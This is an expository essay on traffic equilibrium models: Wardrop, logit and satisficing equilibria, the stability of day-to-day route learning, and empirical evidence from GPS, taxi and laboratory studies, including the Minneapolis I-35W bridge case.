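The logit equilibrium can also approach Wardrop equilibrium as demand grows, even if θ stays fixed. Suppose that two routes have costs of x₁ and 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of travelers on them. At Wardrop equilibrium, two thirds of the travelers take route 1, however many there are. With θ = 0.1, the logit model puts 59 percent of 15 travelers on route 1, but 65 percent of 150. Multiplying demand by ten multiplies the costs at any given split by ten, so it has the same effect on the split as multiplying θ by ten. If costs rise with the fourth power of flow, doubling demand is equivalent to multiplying θ by 16.

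High demand alone is not a reliable guide to how close flows are to Wardrop equilibrium. Li, Chen and Jin found that a network's average ratio of traffic to capacity does not predict how far its logit flows are from Wardrop flows. The argument also assumes that errors do not grow with costs. If drivers misjudge every trip by a fixed percentage, or tolerate a fixed percentage of extra time, multiplying all costs by λ does not change the equilibrium flows. In the probit model with variance proportional to travel time, errors grow only with the square root of λ, so flows still approach Wardrop equilibrium, but more slowly.

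## Whether day-to-day learning reaches these equilibria

An equilibrium is a traffic pattern that would persist if it arose. Whether it arises depends on what drivers do when traffic is out of equilibrium. In *Beyond Equilibrium*, Mahmassani (2004) quotes a 1956 warning from Beckmann and colleagues that an equilibrium "would be just an extreme state of rare occurrence" if nothing tended to restore it after small deviations.

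An equilibrium is locally stable if flows return to it after a small disturbance. It is globally stable if flows reach it from any starting point, for example after a new bridge opens. Watling and Hazelton (2003), in *The Dynamics and equilibria of day-to-day traffic assignment models*, describe a Wardrop equilibrium that is not even locally stable. Two units of traffic choose between two routes that delay each other, with costs

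c₁ = x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and c₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2.

If each route carries 1 unit, both cost 5. But if 0.1 units move to route 1, the costs become 4.8 and 5.1. Route 1 is now faster, so others switch to it until everyone is on it. Likewise, a small shift toward route 2 ends with everyone on route 2. Both outcomes are locally stable Wardrop equilibria.

This cannot happen if each link's cost depends only on its own flow and rises with it. People who switch then make their new route slower and their old one faster, which gives them a reason to go back. But that incentive doesn't determine how many go back. If all 15 travelers in the two-route example take whichever route was faster yesterday, they switch together every day and never split 10 and 5.

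Suppose instead that only a fifth of the travelers reconsider each day, a share Mahmassani uses as an illustration. If all 15 start on route 1, its flow on successive days is 15, 12, 9.6, 10.7, 8.5, 9.8 and 10.9. It stays between 8 and 11 from then on but never settles, because a fifth of the people on the slower route leave it however small the time difference. Beckmann and colleagues thought equilibrium might be reached if fewer people switched as the times converged. They also suggested that drivers might give some weight to older experience.

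### Learning from average travel times

Horowitz (1984), in *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, studied several models of drivers who learn from the past. In a day-to-day model of this kind, travelers keep a valuation sₖ of each route k, update it after each day and choose again the next day. In one version, the new valuation is a weighted average of the old one and the latest cost:

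sₖ(t) = (1 − η) sₖ(t − 1) + η cₖ(t − 1).

The update weight η lies between 0 and 1. If η = 1, travelers remember only yesterday. If η = 0.1, yesterday counts for 10 percent of the valuation, the day before for 9 percent, and so on. Travelers choose by the logit formula, with valuations in place of costs and a sensitivity r in place of θ, so the probability of taking route k is proportional to exp(−r sₖ).

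If valuations and flows stop changing, then sₖ = (1 − η)sₖ + ηcₖ, so sₖ = cₖ. Travelers therefore choose with probabilities proportional to exp(−r cₖ), and their choices produce those same costs. This is the logit form of stochastic user equilibrium with θ = r. Because the weight η cancels, it does not affect where the equilibrium is, but it does affect whether traffic reaches it.

In the two-route example, choices depend only on the difference in valuations, D = s₁ − s₂. The model becomes

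D(t) = (1 − η) D(t − 1) + 2η (x₁(t − 1) − 10), with x₁ = 15 / (1 + exp(rD)).

The table shows the flow on route 1 when r = 1 and travelers' initial valuations are the empty-road times of 10 and 15 minutes.

| Day | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 15.0 |

With η = 0.1, traffic reaches the stochastic equilibrium of 9.70 travelers on route 1 within about a week. With η = 0.5, the number on route 1 ends up alternating between about 15 and 2.5. On one day route 1 takes 25 minutes and route 2 takes 15, and on the next they take 12.5 and 27.5.

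### Smaller errors require slower learning

Near the equilibrium, each day's deviation in D is roughly the previous day's multiplied by a constant, the slope of the map from one day to the next. If D rises slightly, travelers leave route 1 at a rate of r x₁x₂/15 per minute of D, and each of them changes the difference in costs by 2 minutes. The slope is therefore

1 − η (1 + 2r x₁x₂/15).

Deviations die out if the slope lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/(1 + 2r x₁x₂/15).

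| θ = r | Slope at the equilibrium | Stable if η is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 1.73η | anything up to 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 7.9η | below about 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 − 68η | below about 0.029 |
| 100 | 1 − 668η | below about 0.003 |

For large r, the limit is about 0.3/r. Drivers with small errors react sharply to small differences in valuation, so a large share of them switch at once and overshoot unless each day's experience barely changes their valuations. A trip made three weeks ago must still count for more than half as much as yesterday's at θ = 10, as must a trip made seven months ago at θ = 100.

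As errors vanish, so does the range of weights for which learning converges. Watling and Hazelton obtain the same result for two identical routes shared by one unit of traffic, where each costs a + bxᵈ when its flow is x. The slope there is 1 − η(2⁻ᵈdbθ + 1), so steeper cost curves also narrow the range. With b = 3, d = 1 and θ = 2, η must be below 0.5. At η = 0.25, an initial difference of 5 in valuations falls to 0.02 in four days. At η = 0.75, an initial difference of only 0.1 grows until it alternates between 1.68 and −1.68. (Watling and Hazelton give the resulting split as 78 to 22 percent, but their choice formula implies 97 to 3.)

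These are conditions for local stability. In the two-route example, a slightly lower weight is enough for global stability. The product x₁x₂ is never more than 7.5², so if η is below 2/(1 + 7.5r), the slope is between −1 and 1 everywhere and D moves closer to equilibrium every day. For r = 1, this limit on η is 0.235, compared with 0.25 for local stability.

In other networks, the starting point can determine the outcome. Watling and Hazelton discuss an example with 10 travelers in which one route at first becomes more attractive as more people use it, as a bus line does if the operator adds buses to meet demand. There are three stochastic equilibria, with 3.60, 8.40 and 9.95 travelers on the other route. With η = 0.1, the first and last are locally stable. Starting with fewer than 5.13 travelers on that route leads to the first, and starting with more than 8.40 leads to the last. *Stability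 of the stochastic equilibrium assignment problem* (Watling, 1999) developed stability tests for general networks.

A low weight slows learning. Suppose r = 10 and η = 0.01, which is well inside the stable range, and travelers again start with valuations of 10 and 15 minutes. Nearly everyone chooses route 1, so it takes 25 minutes, but its valuation rises by only 0.15 minutes on the first day and more slowly after that. The valuation takes 40 days to reach 15. For more than a month, nearly all travelers spend 25 minutes on route 1 while route 2 is almost empty and takes 15. Horowitz warned that convergence can be too slow to justify the usual assumption that traffic is at or near equilibrium.

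Drivers could start with a high weight and lower it over time. Li and colleagues report Horowitz's proof that the averaging model on two links converges from any start if the weights eventually become small enough and their sum is infinite. A plain average of all past costs, with η = 1/t on day t, meets both conditions. Its weight enters the stable range after about a month at θ = 10 and after about 11 months at θ = 100. The sum must be infinite because travelers may otherwise stop learning too soon. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the initial valuation permanently keeps 29 percent of the total weight, even if it was wrong.

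Lowering the weights still leads to stochastic equilibrium at the given θ. If drivers make no errors, they all take the route with the lower average travel time, so the Wardrop split never occurs on any day. Route 1 is 10 minutes slower than route 2 when everyone takes route 1, and 20 minutes faster when everyone takes route 2. With plain averages, the two routes' average times therefore stay close together only if everyone takes route 1 on two days out of three. Over many days the flows average 10 and 5, as at Wardrop equilibrium, but the average trip takes 26.7 minutes instead of 20.

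The restriction still applies when some travelers keep their route out of habit. If only a share α of travelers reconsider on any day, and they rely only on yesterday's times, the slope at the equilibrium is the same as before, with α in place of η. At θ = 10, the process converges only if fewer than 3 percent of travelers reconsider their route each day.

The averaging model also assumes that drivers have a lot of information, because they update their valuation of every route each day, including routes they did not take. A driver who spent 25 minutes on route 1 has to learn from the radio or a colleague that route 2 took 15.

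### Where satisficers stop

Satisficers have less reason to overshoot, because they stop switching before the routes take equal time. Ye and Yang (2017), in *Rational Behavior Adjustment Process with Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium*, model this in continuous time. Travelers move from route s to route k at the rate

fₛ × (cₛ − cₖ − ε), or zero if this is negative.

Travelers leave a route at a higher rate when more of them use it and when its travel time is further above the fastest route's time plus a tolerance ε. Once every used route is within ε of the fastest, nobody switches routes, and the flow pattern is a satisficing user equilibrium.

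With separable, nondecreasing costs, moving a traveler to a route that is more than ε faster lowers the Beckmann potential by more than ε. The potential cannot fall below its minimum, so this process must come to rest, and total switching is at most the initial excess over the minimum divided by ε. If all 15 travelers start on route 1 and ε = 2, the excess is 25, which allows at most 12.5 switches. Only 4 travelers actually switch, because switching tapers off as the flow on route 1 approaches 11.

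If everyone starts on route 2, the flow on route 1 instead rises toward 9. If it starts between 9 and 11, it stays where it is. The satisficing model therefore makes a single prediction once the modeler supplies a starting point and an adjustment rule, and the prediction depends on both. Ye and Yang tested 30 starting points on a network with three routes and 10 travelers. With a band of zero, all 30 led to the Wardrop equilibrium. With a band of 0.3, they led to 22 different equilibria under the switching rule above and to 10 under another standard rule, which adjusts all route flows together.

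A temporary disruption can therefore have permanent effects. Suppose traffic is at Wardrop equilibrium, with 10 travelers on route 1, and the city closes route 2 for a month. When it reopens, travelers return to it only until 11 remain on route 1, and total travel time settles at 307 minutes, up from 300. If the city closes route 1 instead, 9 travelers eventually return to it and the total falls to 297. A bridge collapse in Minneapolis was a real case of this kind.

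The details of the rule can determine whether the process is even well defined. In another of Ye and Yang's examples, three routes take 11, 13 and 30 minutes and the band is 2 minutes. Under an earlier model, people leaving the slowest route divide equally between the two acceptable ones. But as traffic arrives, the 13-minute route slows down twice as fast as the 11-minute one, so it immediately falls outside the band. It must then lose traffic, which brings it back inside, so traffic cannot move continuously from that point and still follow the rule.

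Randomness in route choice can erase the influence of the initial flows. *The Long Term Behaviour of Day-to-Day Traffic Assignment Models* (Smith, Hazelton, Lo and colleagues, 2013) explains that models without randomness may reach different equilibria from different initial flows, while random models, under certain assumptions, settle into a single long-run distribution. In the smallest example that Watling and Hazelton give, two drivers choose between two routes that each take 10 minutes plus 5 per driver, using the logit formula with θ = 0.1 and the previous day's times. In the long run they share a route on 56 percent of days, whichever routes they started on, compared with 50 percent if they chose by tossing coins. Satisficers who occasionally tried another route at random would likewise drift within the band instead of staying where past events had left them, though the effect of a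 closure might take years to fade.

### Adjustment that does reach Wardrop equilibrium

If ε = 0, the switching rule becomes the one Smith (1984) proposed in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*. Travelers leave a slower route for a faster one at a rate equal to the flow on the slower route times the difference in cost. In the two-route example, the flow on route 1 approaches 10 from any starting flow. Smith proved that traffic always approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria if roads have no strict capacity limits and costs are monotone, meaning the condition for strong monotonicity holds with α = 0.

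His proof doesn't need a Beckmann potential, so it covers links that affect each other asymmetrically. It uses a measure of disequilibrium that adds up, over all pairs of routes, the flow on the slower route times the square of the difference in cost. With 12 travelers on route 1, 3 on route 2 and a cost difference of 4, the measure is 12 × 4² = 192. This measure, called a Lyapunov function, falls as long as anyone is on a slower route and is zero only at a Wardrop equilibrium.

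Smith's drivers are not perfect optimizers, since those on a slower route switch gradually instead of all at once. But Li and colleagues argue that such continuous-time models still require a high degree of rationality, because drivers know the current travel time on every route exactly, never try a slower route to see whether it has improved, and stay where they are when routes tie, although they would lose nothing by moving. Suppose the Wardrop equilibrium has 10 travelers on route 1 and 5 on route 2. If one in ten travelers on each route tried the other, 1 would leave route 1 and only 0.5 would arrive, so the equilibrium split would not last. This is a form of the game theorist John Harsanyi's instability problem, in which nobody has a reason to choose equally good routes in the exact proportions that equilibrium requires.

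Continuous-time models also leave out overshooting. Watling and Hazelton object that commuters repeat a trip only once a day, so a continuous-time analysis identifies only equilibria that would be stable if adjustment were slow enough. In a daily version of Smith's rule, suppose that a share k of the people on the slower route switch for each minute of difference. If route 1 has u travelers too many, it is 2u minutes slower, and about 20ku of them leave. If it has u too few, about 10ku people leave route 2, which carries half as many. Over the two steps, deviations shrink only if k is below 0.15.

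This limit is much less strict than the one for logit drivers who make almost no errors, because fewer drivers switch when the difference in travel time is smaller, as Beckmann and colleagues had suggested. On other networks, a fixed step may not be enough to reach equilibrium. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages* analyzes a general process of this type. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages for Calculating Equilibrium* shows that if route costs are monotone and vary smoothly with flow, a fixed step eventually brings traffic close to equilibrium, and suitably decreasing steps bring it all the way.

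Continuous-time processes can also reach stochastic equilibrium. Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, adapted the switching rule to drivers who misperceive costs. Akamatsu, Satsukawa and Oyama (2023), in *Global stability of day-to-day dynamics for schedule-based Markovian transit assignment*, describe a related family of processes for which the objective function in Fisk's program is the Lyapunov function. These results hold for any finite θ because each adjustment is infinitely small. The range of η in the averaging model is narrow because drivers' choices are highly sensitive to cost and adjustments happen in daily steps.

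### An equilibrium that local adjustment cannot reach

The favorable results for route choice depend on how congestion works in these models, and commuters who choose when to leave face a different problem. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, study travelers who all pass through one bottleneck. Each traveler's cost is the time she spends in the queue plus a penalty for every minute she arrives early or late. The penalties vary continuously across travelers, and those with a higher penalty for arriving early have a lower penalty for arriving late.

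They prove that this model has exactly one equilibrium, in which each traveler has a single best departure time. They then consider every process in which travelers keep their order and shift their departure in whichever direction would slightly lower their cost if the queue stayed the same. None of these processes is guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium, even from starting points arbitrarily close to it. Harsanyi's problem does not cause this, because no traveler is indifferent between options at the equilibrium.

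Suppose the queue exceeds its equilibrium length by the most at 8:00. Travelers who arrive just before 8:00 face a queue that is growing too quickly. They would gain by arriving a little earlier, so they leave home earlier. But the bottleneck releases cars at a fixed rate and everyone keeps the same place in line, so they get through at the same time as before and only wait longer. As a result, the largest deviation from equilibrium never shrinks.

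The theorem does not cover travelers who overtake one another or jump to a very different departure time. Bar-Gera and colleagues expect processes that allow these moves to be even less stable, and they cite several that other researchers found unstable. In one set of simulations, a logit process converged to stochastic equilibrium only when travelers cared enough about factors other than queues and punctuality. Larger errors made learning more stable in these simulations too. Yet actual traffic is fairly similar from day to day, once researchers allow for weekdays, seasons and incidents. Bar-Gera and colleagues regard this as a puzzle, since either the models of learning or the model of the bottleneck could be at fault.

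## What observed route choices show

Traffic that looks much the same every weekday has settled into a pattern, though not necessarily a Wardrop equilibrium. If the pattern were far from one, there would be little reason to ask how boundedly rational drivers reach Wardrop equilibrium. Researchers have studied how close traffic comes to it, both on real roads and in laboratories.

### Do drivers take the fastest route?

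Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked 143 drivers in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area by GPS for up to 13 weeks in 2008. The drivers made 25,157 trips, including 6,059 commutes. Zhu and Levinson used the speeds these cars recorded across the network to estimate travel times on routes that a driver had not taken. Only 34 percent of all trips, and 13.5 percent of commutes, followed the fastest route exactly. Including trips that differed from the fastest route over no more than 10 percent of their length raises the shares to about 40 and 21.7 percent. From these data, Zhu and Levinson rejected the assumption that people take the shortest path.

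These percentages are a poor test of Wardrop equilibrium, because several routes can tie for fastest. In the two-route example, both routes take 20 minutes at equilibrium, but a computer that lists only one as the fastest would count 5 or 10 of the 15 travelers as mistaken. The time drivers lose is a more informative measure. The chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest one in about half of the trips, and less than 5 minutes slower in almost 90 percent. But 5 minutes is a fifth of the average commute in the area, and about 30 percent of commutes took at least 20 percent longer than necessary.

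Some of this lost time may not be real. Suppose two routes both take 20 minutes, and a researcher estimates each time with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 minute. One route will look faster by chance, and the average driver will seem to lose 34 seconds, although nobody could do better. Short errands also distort the results. A trip in this study could include a stop of up to 5 minutes, so a parent who dropped off a child may appear to have taken a pointless detour.

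A second GPS study, by Tang, Levinson and Cheng, also found that most travelers used routes longer than the shortest. How much longer depended partly on trip length, the number of turns and the driver's age. In the second study, more than half of the commutes took at least 5 minutes longer than the fastest route, compared with little more than a tenth of the trips in the first, according to *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching* (Di, Liu and colleagues, 2016). Different drivers may partly explain this gap, but the second study also took its travel times from a different source, the navigation company TomTom.

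In an experiment, the researcher knows the travel times exactly. *Travel time and bounded rationality in travellers' route choice behaviour* reports on 496 people who made 5,535 route choices on a computer. They took the fastest route in 60.5 percent of trips, and in 80 percent when the alternatives took at least 30 percent longer. Only a tenth of them chose the fastest route every time. Participants responded to relative rather than absolute differences in travel time. This counts against the additive indifference band and the ordinary logit model, which both use absolute differences.

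Random misperception can account for some of the variety in drivers' routes. For 657 trips to work by 95 of their drivers, Zhu and Levinson repeatedly added random errors to the travel time on each link and found the route that then looked fastest, much as modelers do for the probit model. After 192 draws, this method had found 63 percent of the routes people actually used, counting an overlap of 80 percent as a match. The fastest route by average travel time matched only 16 percent. With up to 192 candidates per trip, some matches must be due to chance, and the method still missed more than a third of the routes.

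### Average flows and individual choices

A model can predict the traffic on each road well but predict individual drivers' routes poorly. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018) tested both kinds of prediction on about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers in Shenzhen, China, on one weekday. They sent every trip along the fastest route, with travel times fixed at their observed values, and compared the result with what the taxis did. They repeated this with travel times on empty roads, and then with times that include the delay a vehicle causes to others, which correspond to Wardrop's second criterion, the lowest average journey time.

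| Travel times used to assign trips | Routes predicted to within 10 percent of length | Variance in traffic across junctions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 38.2% | 89% |
| Empty roads | 37.6% | 75% |
| Including delay to others | 26.3% | 60% |

Empty-road travel times predict the taxi drivers' individual routes almost as well as observed times do, so these routes alone give little evidence that drivers respond to congestion. The difference appears only in the total number of taxis on each road, where many individual deviations cancel out. Empty-road times predict too many taxis on the main east–west roads, which suggests that drivers expect congestion there and avoid some of it.

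A busy junction in the city center stays busy under almost any assumption about route choice, so the improvement from 75 percent for empty roads to 89 percent is better evidence than the 89 percent alone. The test can also fail when traffic is in perfect equilibrium. In the two-route example, both routes take 20 minutes, but a program that sends every trip along a single fastest route puts all 15 travelers on the same road. Taxi drivers may also know a city better than most other drivers do.

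Laboratory games show the same contrast between totals and individuals. In 2007, the economist Reinhard Selten and colleagues published an experiment in which groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The roads took equally long when 12 people used the main road and 6 the side road. Average use came very close to this split, but people kept switching until the end, so the numbers on each road still fluctuated. People who learned the travel times on both roads switched less than those who learned only their own, and those who switched often tended to earn less.

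Average flows alone are therefore weak evidence that traffic is at equilibrium, because they also match the Wardrop split in the earlier example, where everyone takes the same route on any given day. The GPS data suggest that real traffic is closer to equilibrium than in that example, with most used routes within a few minutes of the fastest. The pattern to explain is an approximate tendency toward equal travel times, with a great deal of individual variation.

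### The Minneapolis bridge

On August 1, 2007, the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi River in Minneapolis collapsed. About 140,000 daily users had to find another way across or cancel their trips, and the authorities added a lane in each direction to the nearby I-94 bridge. A replacement opened in the same place on September 18, 2008, and the extra lanes on I-94 closed the following month. But the new bridge carried about 100,000 trips a day, 29 percent fewer than the old one.

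If the roads and the demand for travel were the same as before, all the traffic would return under a Wardrop equilibrium with unique link flows or under a logit equilibrium. It might not return under a satisficing equilibrium, because the flows can depend on the initial traffic pattern. The bridge therefore seems to offer a rare chance to distinguish the models.

Di examined the same 143 drivers that Zhu and Levinson had tracked by GPS, starting two to three weeks before the bridge reopened. Of these drivers, 78 could get to work faster by using the new bridge.

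| | Took the new bridge | Kept their route |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users of the old bridge | 36 | 8 |
| Other drivers | 11 | 23 |
| Average time the new bridge saved or would have saved | 1.9 minutes (13.0%) | 1.0 minute (5.4%) |

Drivers who kept their route had less to gain from switching, as an indifference band would predict. In her 2014 thesis, Di first estimated the band by inspection. Of the 18 former users who could save more than 10 percent of their travel time, 17 switched. For the other drivers, she put the threshold at 14 percent, above which 4 out of 5 switched.

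She then estimated the bands by regression and reported 8.9 percent for former users, with an interval from 1.1 to 53.8 percent. The labels appear to be reversed, because they imply a narrower band for the other drivers, only a third of whom switched. Another regression in the thesis implies that half of the former users would switch for a saving of about 2 percent, while half of the other drivers would switch only for a saving of about 11 percent.

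The later paper by Di and colleagues uses the same 78 people and assumes their bands are lognormally distributed, with an estimated mean of 6.56 percent. The parameters imply that half of drivers have a band below 5 percent and 95 percent have one between about 1 and 21 percent. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.17 percent, but its parameters imply about 5.5 percent. In a second version, the band depends on a driver's experience of the bridge. It ranges from about 1 percent for some former users of the old bridge to 19 percent for people who had not used it and were afraid of driving on the new one. Only 12 of the 78 said they were worried, so the estimated effect of fear is uncertain.

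Much of the evidence for indifference bands in these estimates comes from an assumption in the model. The model treats a driver's perceived saving as the true saving multiplied by a positive random factor, so no driver can mistakenly think that the new bridge is slower, and any driver who does not use it must have an indifference band. But drivers can easily misjudge an average saving of 1 minute on a 19-minute trip. The saving is also hard to measure, especially for drivers who never used the new bridge, because their travel times on it had to be estimated from the speeds of other cars.

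The table doesn't fit very well with habit, the explanation Di and colleagues favor for the band. By September 2008, former users had spent a year on other routes, so a habit formed in that year should have discouraged them from switching as much as anyone else. Yet 82 percent of them switched, compared with 32 percent of the others, who had slightly more time to gain on average. Perhaps former users knew the route better, or had chosen the old bridge because they liked it. Neither explanation requires drivers to have tolerated a route they knew was slower.

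Lower demand during the economic crisis of 2008 may be another cause, but Di cites evidence that total travel in the region fell only slightly, not enough to account for the missing 40,000 trips. Traffic on the I-94 bridge returned to its level before the collapse, so the missing drivers were not using it either. They must have used smaller bridges, changed their destinations or stopped making the trip. A sample of people who still commuted across the river can't show how many had moved house or changed jobs.

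The sample also does not reproduce the fall in traffic it is meant to explain. Of the 78 drivers, 47 took the new bridge, while only 44 had regularly used the old one. The researchers chose these drivers because the bridge would save them time, so they may not resemble the drivers who stopped using the crossing. The case shows that route choices can depend on past experience, but it is weak evidence that an indifference band caused the fall in traffic.

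### Estimates of learning and sensitivity

To estimate how drivers learn, researchers need to observe choices over many days. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for estimating the update weight η and the sensitivity θ in the averaging model described earlier, and applies it to simulated, laboratory and real data.

In simulations, the method generally recovered the values of η and θ that the researchers had chosen. The real data come from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where vehicles recorded an average of 3,127 trips each evening rush hour from March to May 2022. Wu and colleagues selected three origin-destination pairs with clearly different routes. They describe one in detail, from the university hospital to a highway interchange, where drivers could take a highway or local roads through downtown. The highway took 11.0 minutes on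 average and the local roads 11.9, yet about a third of the observed drivers took the local roads.

The estimates for the three pairs together are 0.39 per minute for θ and 0.024 for η. This θ corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of 3.3 minutes, which is large for an 11-minute trip. Because η is low, drivers' initial valuations take about 28 weekdays to lose half their weight. In the two-route example, learning with these values would be stable, since η only has to be below about 0.5. But it would lead to the stochastic equilibrium for θ = 0.39, with 9.35 travelers on route 1 instead of 10.

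The sample is small, with at most 10 commuters a day on the hospital route. The data are anonymous daily counts, so they cannot show whether the same person changed routes. The low η may also partly reflect lasting preferences. Wu and colleagues estimate that drivers initially valued the highway as if it were 2.4 minutes faster than the local roads, although the true difference was 0.9 minutes. If drivers simply like the highway, that preference could look like a slowly fading old belief in a model that omits it.

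The Minneapolis drivers seem to have adjusted faster. Di found that they took 3 days on average to settle on a bridge after the reopening, and at least half settled immediately. However, a new bridge gets more news coverage than a highway that becomes a minute slower. Sensitivity to travel time looks more similar in the two cities. With θ = 0.39, the logit model predicts that 64 percent of drivers would take a route that saves 1.5 minutes, the average saving available in Minneapolis, and 60 percent of the 78 drivers did. The match may be a coincidence, and a logit model based on travel time alone cannot explain why former users were much more likely to switch than others.

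In earlier laboratory experiments by Mahmassani and colleagues, people choosing routes in a traffic simulator showed wider indifference bands than the bridge study found. Di and colleagues cite bands of 19 percent for choices before a trip and 18 percent for route changes during it. They warn that a band estimated in one place or situation may not apply in another.

### What could refute each model

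Wardrop equilibrium in travel times makes the strictest prediction of the three models, so it is the easiest to refute with data. If two used routes between the same places take 11.0 and 11.9 minutes, the exact condition fails. Drivers might accept the extra 0.9 minutes because they enjoy the local roads, but if the model allows any such preference, it too can fit any flows. It is then testable only if the modeler measures these preferences independently or assumes that they stay the same when traffic changes.

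Even when cost means only travel time, satisficing has a free parameter, the width of the band, and a wide enough band permits every possible split of traffic. In the two-route example, 20 minutes is enough. In the Minneapolis GPS data, a 5-minute band would cover almost 90 percent of trips, but the definition requires every used route to be within the band. Di notes that almost no commuter chose a route 20 minutes slower than the fastest, but a 20-minute band is almost as long as the average commute and would rule out very little.

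The model becomes testable if researchers estimate the band from one set of choices and use it to predict another. The Minneapolis data allow a rough test. A driver whose route takes 20 percent longer than the fastest could save a sixth of her travel time by switching. According to the lognormal distribution estimated from the bridge data, only about 5 percent of drivers have a band wide enough to pass up such a saving. Allowing for the misperception in the same model raises the share who would stay to about 12 percent. But among the larger group from which these drivers came, about 30 percent of commutes were at least that much slower than the fastest route. Errands and errors in the estimated travel times may explain part of the gap. If they don't explain all of it, either the estimated bands are too narrow or drivers choose routes for reasons besides time.

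The stochastic model has a similar weakness if the modeler may choose any distribution of errors. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, the stochastic model's counterpart in game theory, can then fit any choice frequencies in any one game. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the general theory.

If the error distribution is fixed, the model can be tested, because a single θ must fit the split between routes both before and after travel times change. In the computer experiment, people responded to relative rather than absolute differences in travel time, which contradicts the ordinary logit model. A researcher can revise the model to use relative differences, but should then test it on data other than the choices that prompted the revision.

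Models of how travelers learn are also hard to confirm. Wu and colleagues simulated drivers who follow Smith's switching rule, then fitted the averaging model to their choices. Although it was the wrong model, it predicted later route shares reasonably well, especially when fitted to 80 days of data. They conclude that a good fit does not show that travelers learn the way the model assumes.

Wu and colleagues reanalyzed a laboratory experiment in which one link usually had a cost of 1 but had a cost of 20 a fifth of the time. When participants had to commit to a route at the start, the averaging model captured most of the daily variation in their choices. Its predictions were much worse when participants learned the link's cost on the way and could still change route, because the model learns only between trips and cannot respond to information received during one.

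## Whether convergence in a limit explains Wardrop equilibrium

As the band or the errors shrink to zero, satisficing user equilibrium and stochastic user equilibrium both approach Wardrop equilibrium. It is tempting to conclude that boundedly rational behavior explains Wardrop equilibrium. Li and colleagues reject this conclusion. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. The two models coincide with Wardrop equilibrium only when the band or the errors are zero.
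2. Travelers with no band and no errors are perfectly rational.
3. A boundedly rational explanation of an equilibrium requires travelers whose rationality is still bounded when they are in it.

If all three are true, the limit does not explain Wardrop equilibrium (WE). In their words, it "lends no legitimacy to WE if one insists rationality must always be bounded".

### Testing the premises

Every Wardrop equilibrium is also a satisficing equilibrium, whatever the band, so the claim that the models coincide with Wardrop equilibrium only at zero is literally false for satisficing. But the satisficing model predicts the Wardrop split only when the band is zero. With a 2-minute band in the two-route example, it allows every x₁ from 9 to 11 and gives no reason to expect 10.

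Logit travelers use two routes equally often when both take the same time. With errors of any fixed size, the logit model therefore gives the Wardrop split only if that split is even across all available routes, as on two identical roads. Li and colleagues make the more general claim that errors cannot make one route more popular when true costs are equal, but asymmetric errors can. Suppose that 10 travelers overestimate route 2 by 1 minute and 5 underestimate it by 2 minutes, so that the errors average zero. When both routes take 20 minutes, 10 travelers think route 1 is faster and 5 think route 2 is, which is the Wardrop split.

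This match is a coincidence. With 25 travelers, Wardrop equilibrium puts 15 on route 1, but if two thirds of them overestimate the travel time on route 2, 16.7 will prefer route 1 when the times are equal. A modeler would have to know the Wardrop split to choose errors that reproduce it.

Calling travelers at the limit perfectly rational agrees with common usage in game theory. Chen, Friedman and Thisse (1997), in *Boundedly rational Nash equilibrium*, use the logit formula to place players on a scale from uniformly random choice to complete rationality. The scale measures only how reliably people choose the best option, so a traveler at the top of it need not predict what other drivers will do or plan beyond today's trip.

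The claim matters only for drivers who misjudge travel times. If the errors instead represent tastes, such as a preference for scenery, travelers are rational at every θ, and a larger θ means only that those tastes matter less.

The remaining demand is that travelers still be boundedly rational at the equilibrium itself. This demand is reasonable if the aim is to explain exact Wardrop equilibrium, but exact equilibrium may not need explaining.

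### Is it enough to be close?

Nobody has observed a city in exact Wardrop equilibrium. Li and colleagues concede that real traffic may never become truly stationary, and that a fairly stable pattern could be a satisficing equilibrium, a stochastic equilibrium or a crude Wardrop equilibrium. If traffic only comes close to Wardrop equilibrium, small positive bounds on rationality may fully explain the observed pattern. Engineers who ignore air resistance can still explain why a dropped hammer takes about a second to fall 5 meters, even though real hammers fall through air.

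The two-route example shows how small the bounds must be.

| Distance of x₁ from the Wardrop value of 10 | Widest band that guarantees it | Largest logit errors that allow it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 traveler | 2 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| At most 0.1 travelers | 12 seconds | 23 seconds |

Drivers who misjudge a 20-minute trip by 6 minutes are not close to perfectly rational, yet 9 of the 10 expected travelers still take route 1. But the general bounds from the convergence proofs guarantee a distance of at most 1 traveler only if the band is 8 seconds or the standard deviation of the errors is 7 seconds. The objection therefore depends on how strongly congestion corrects mistakes in a particular network.

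Estimates from real drivers, though uncertain, favor the objection. If travelers in the example had the sensitivity estimated in Ann Arbor, 9.35 of them would take route 1. If they all had a band of 6.6 percent, the average estimated from the Minneapolis bridge, x₁ would lie between 9.4 and 10.6.

One reply is that these figures show only that Wardrop equilibrium is a good approximation. When travelers split 9.35 and 5.65, they are in a stochastic equilibrium, but the routes still differ by 1.3 minutes, whereas Wardrop's condition requires all used routes to take the same time. Li and colleagues add that a stochastic equilibrium depends on hidden behavioral parameters that can vary with place, time and population, while Wardrop equilibrium provides a fixed benchmark. This is a good reason for planners to keep using Wardrop equilibrium, but it is not evidence about how drivers behave.

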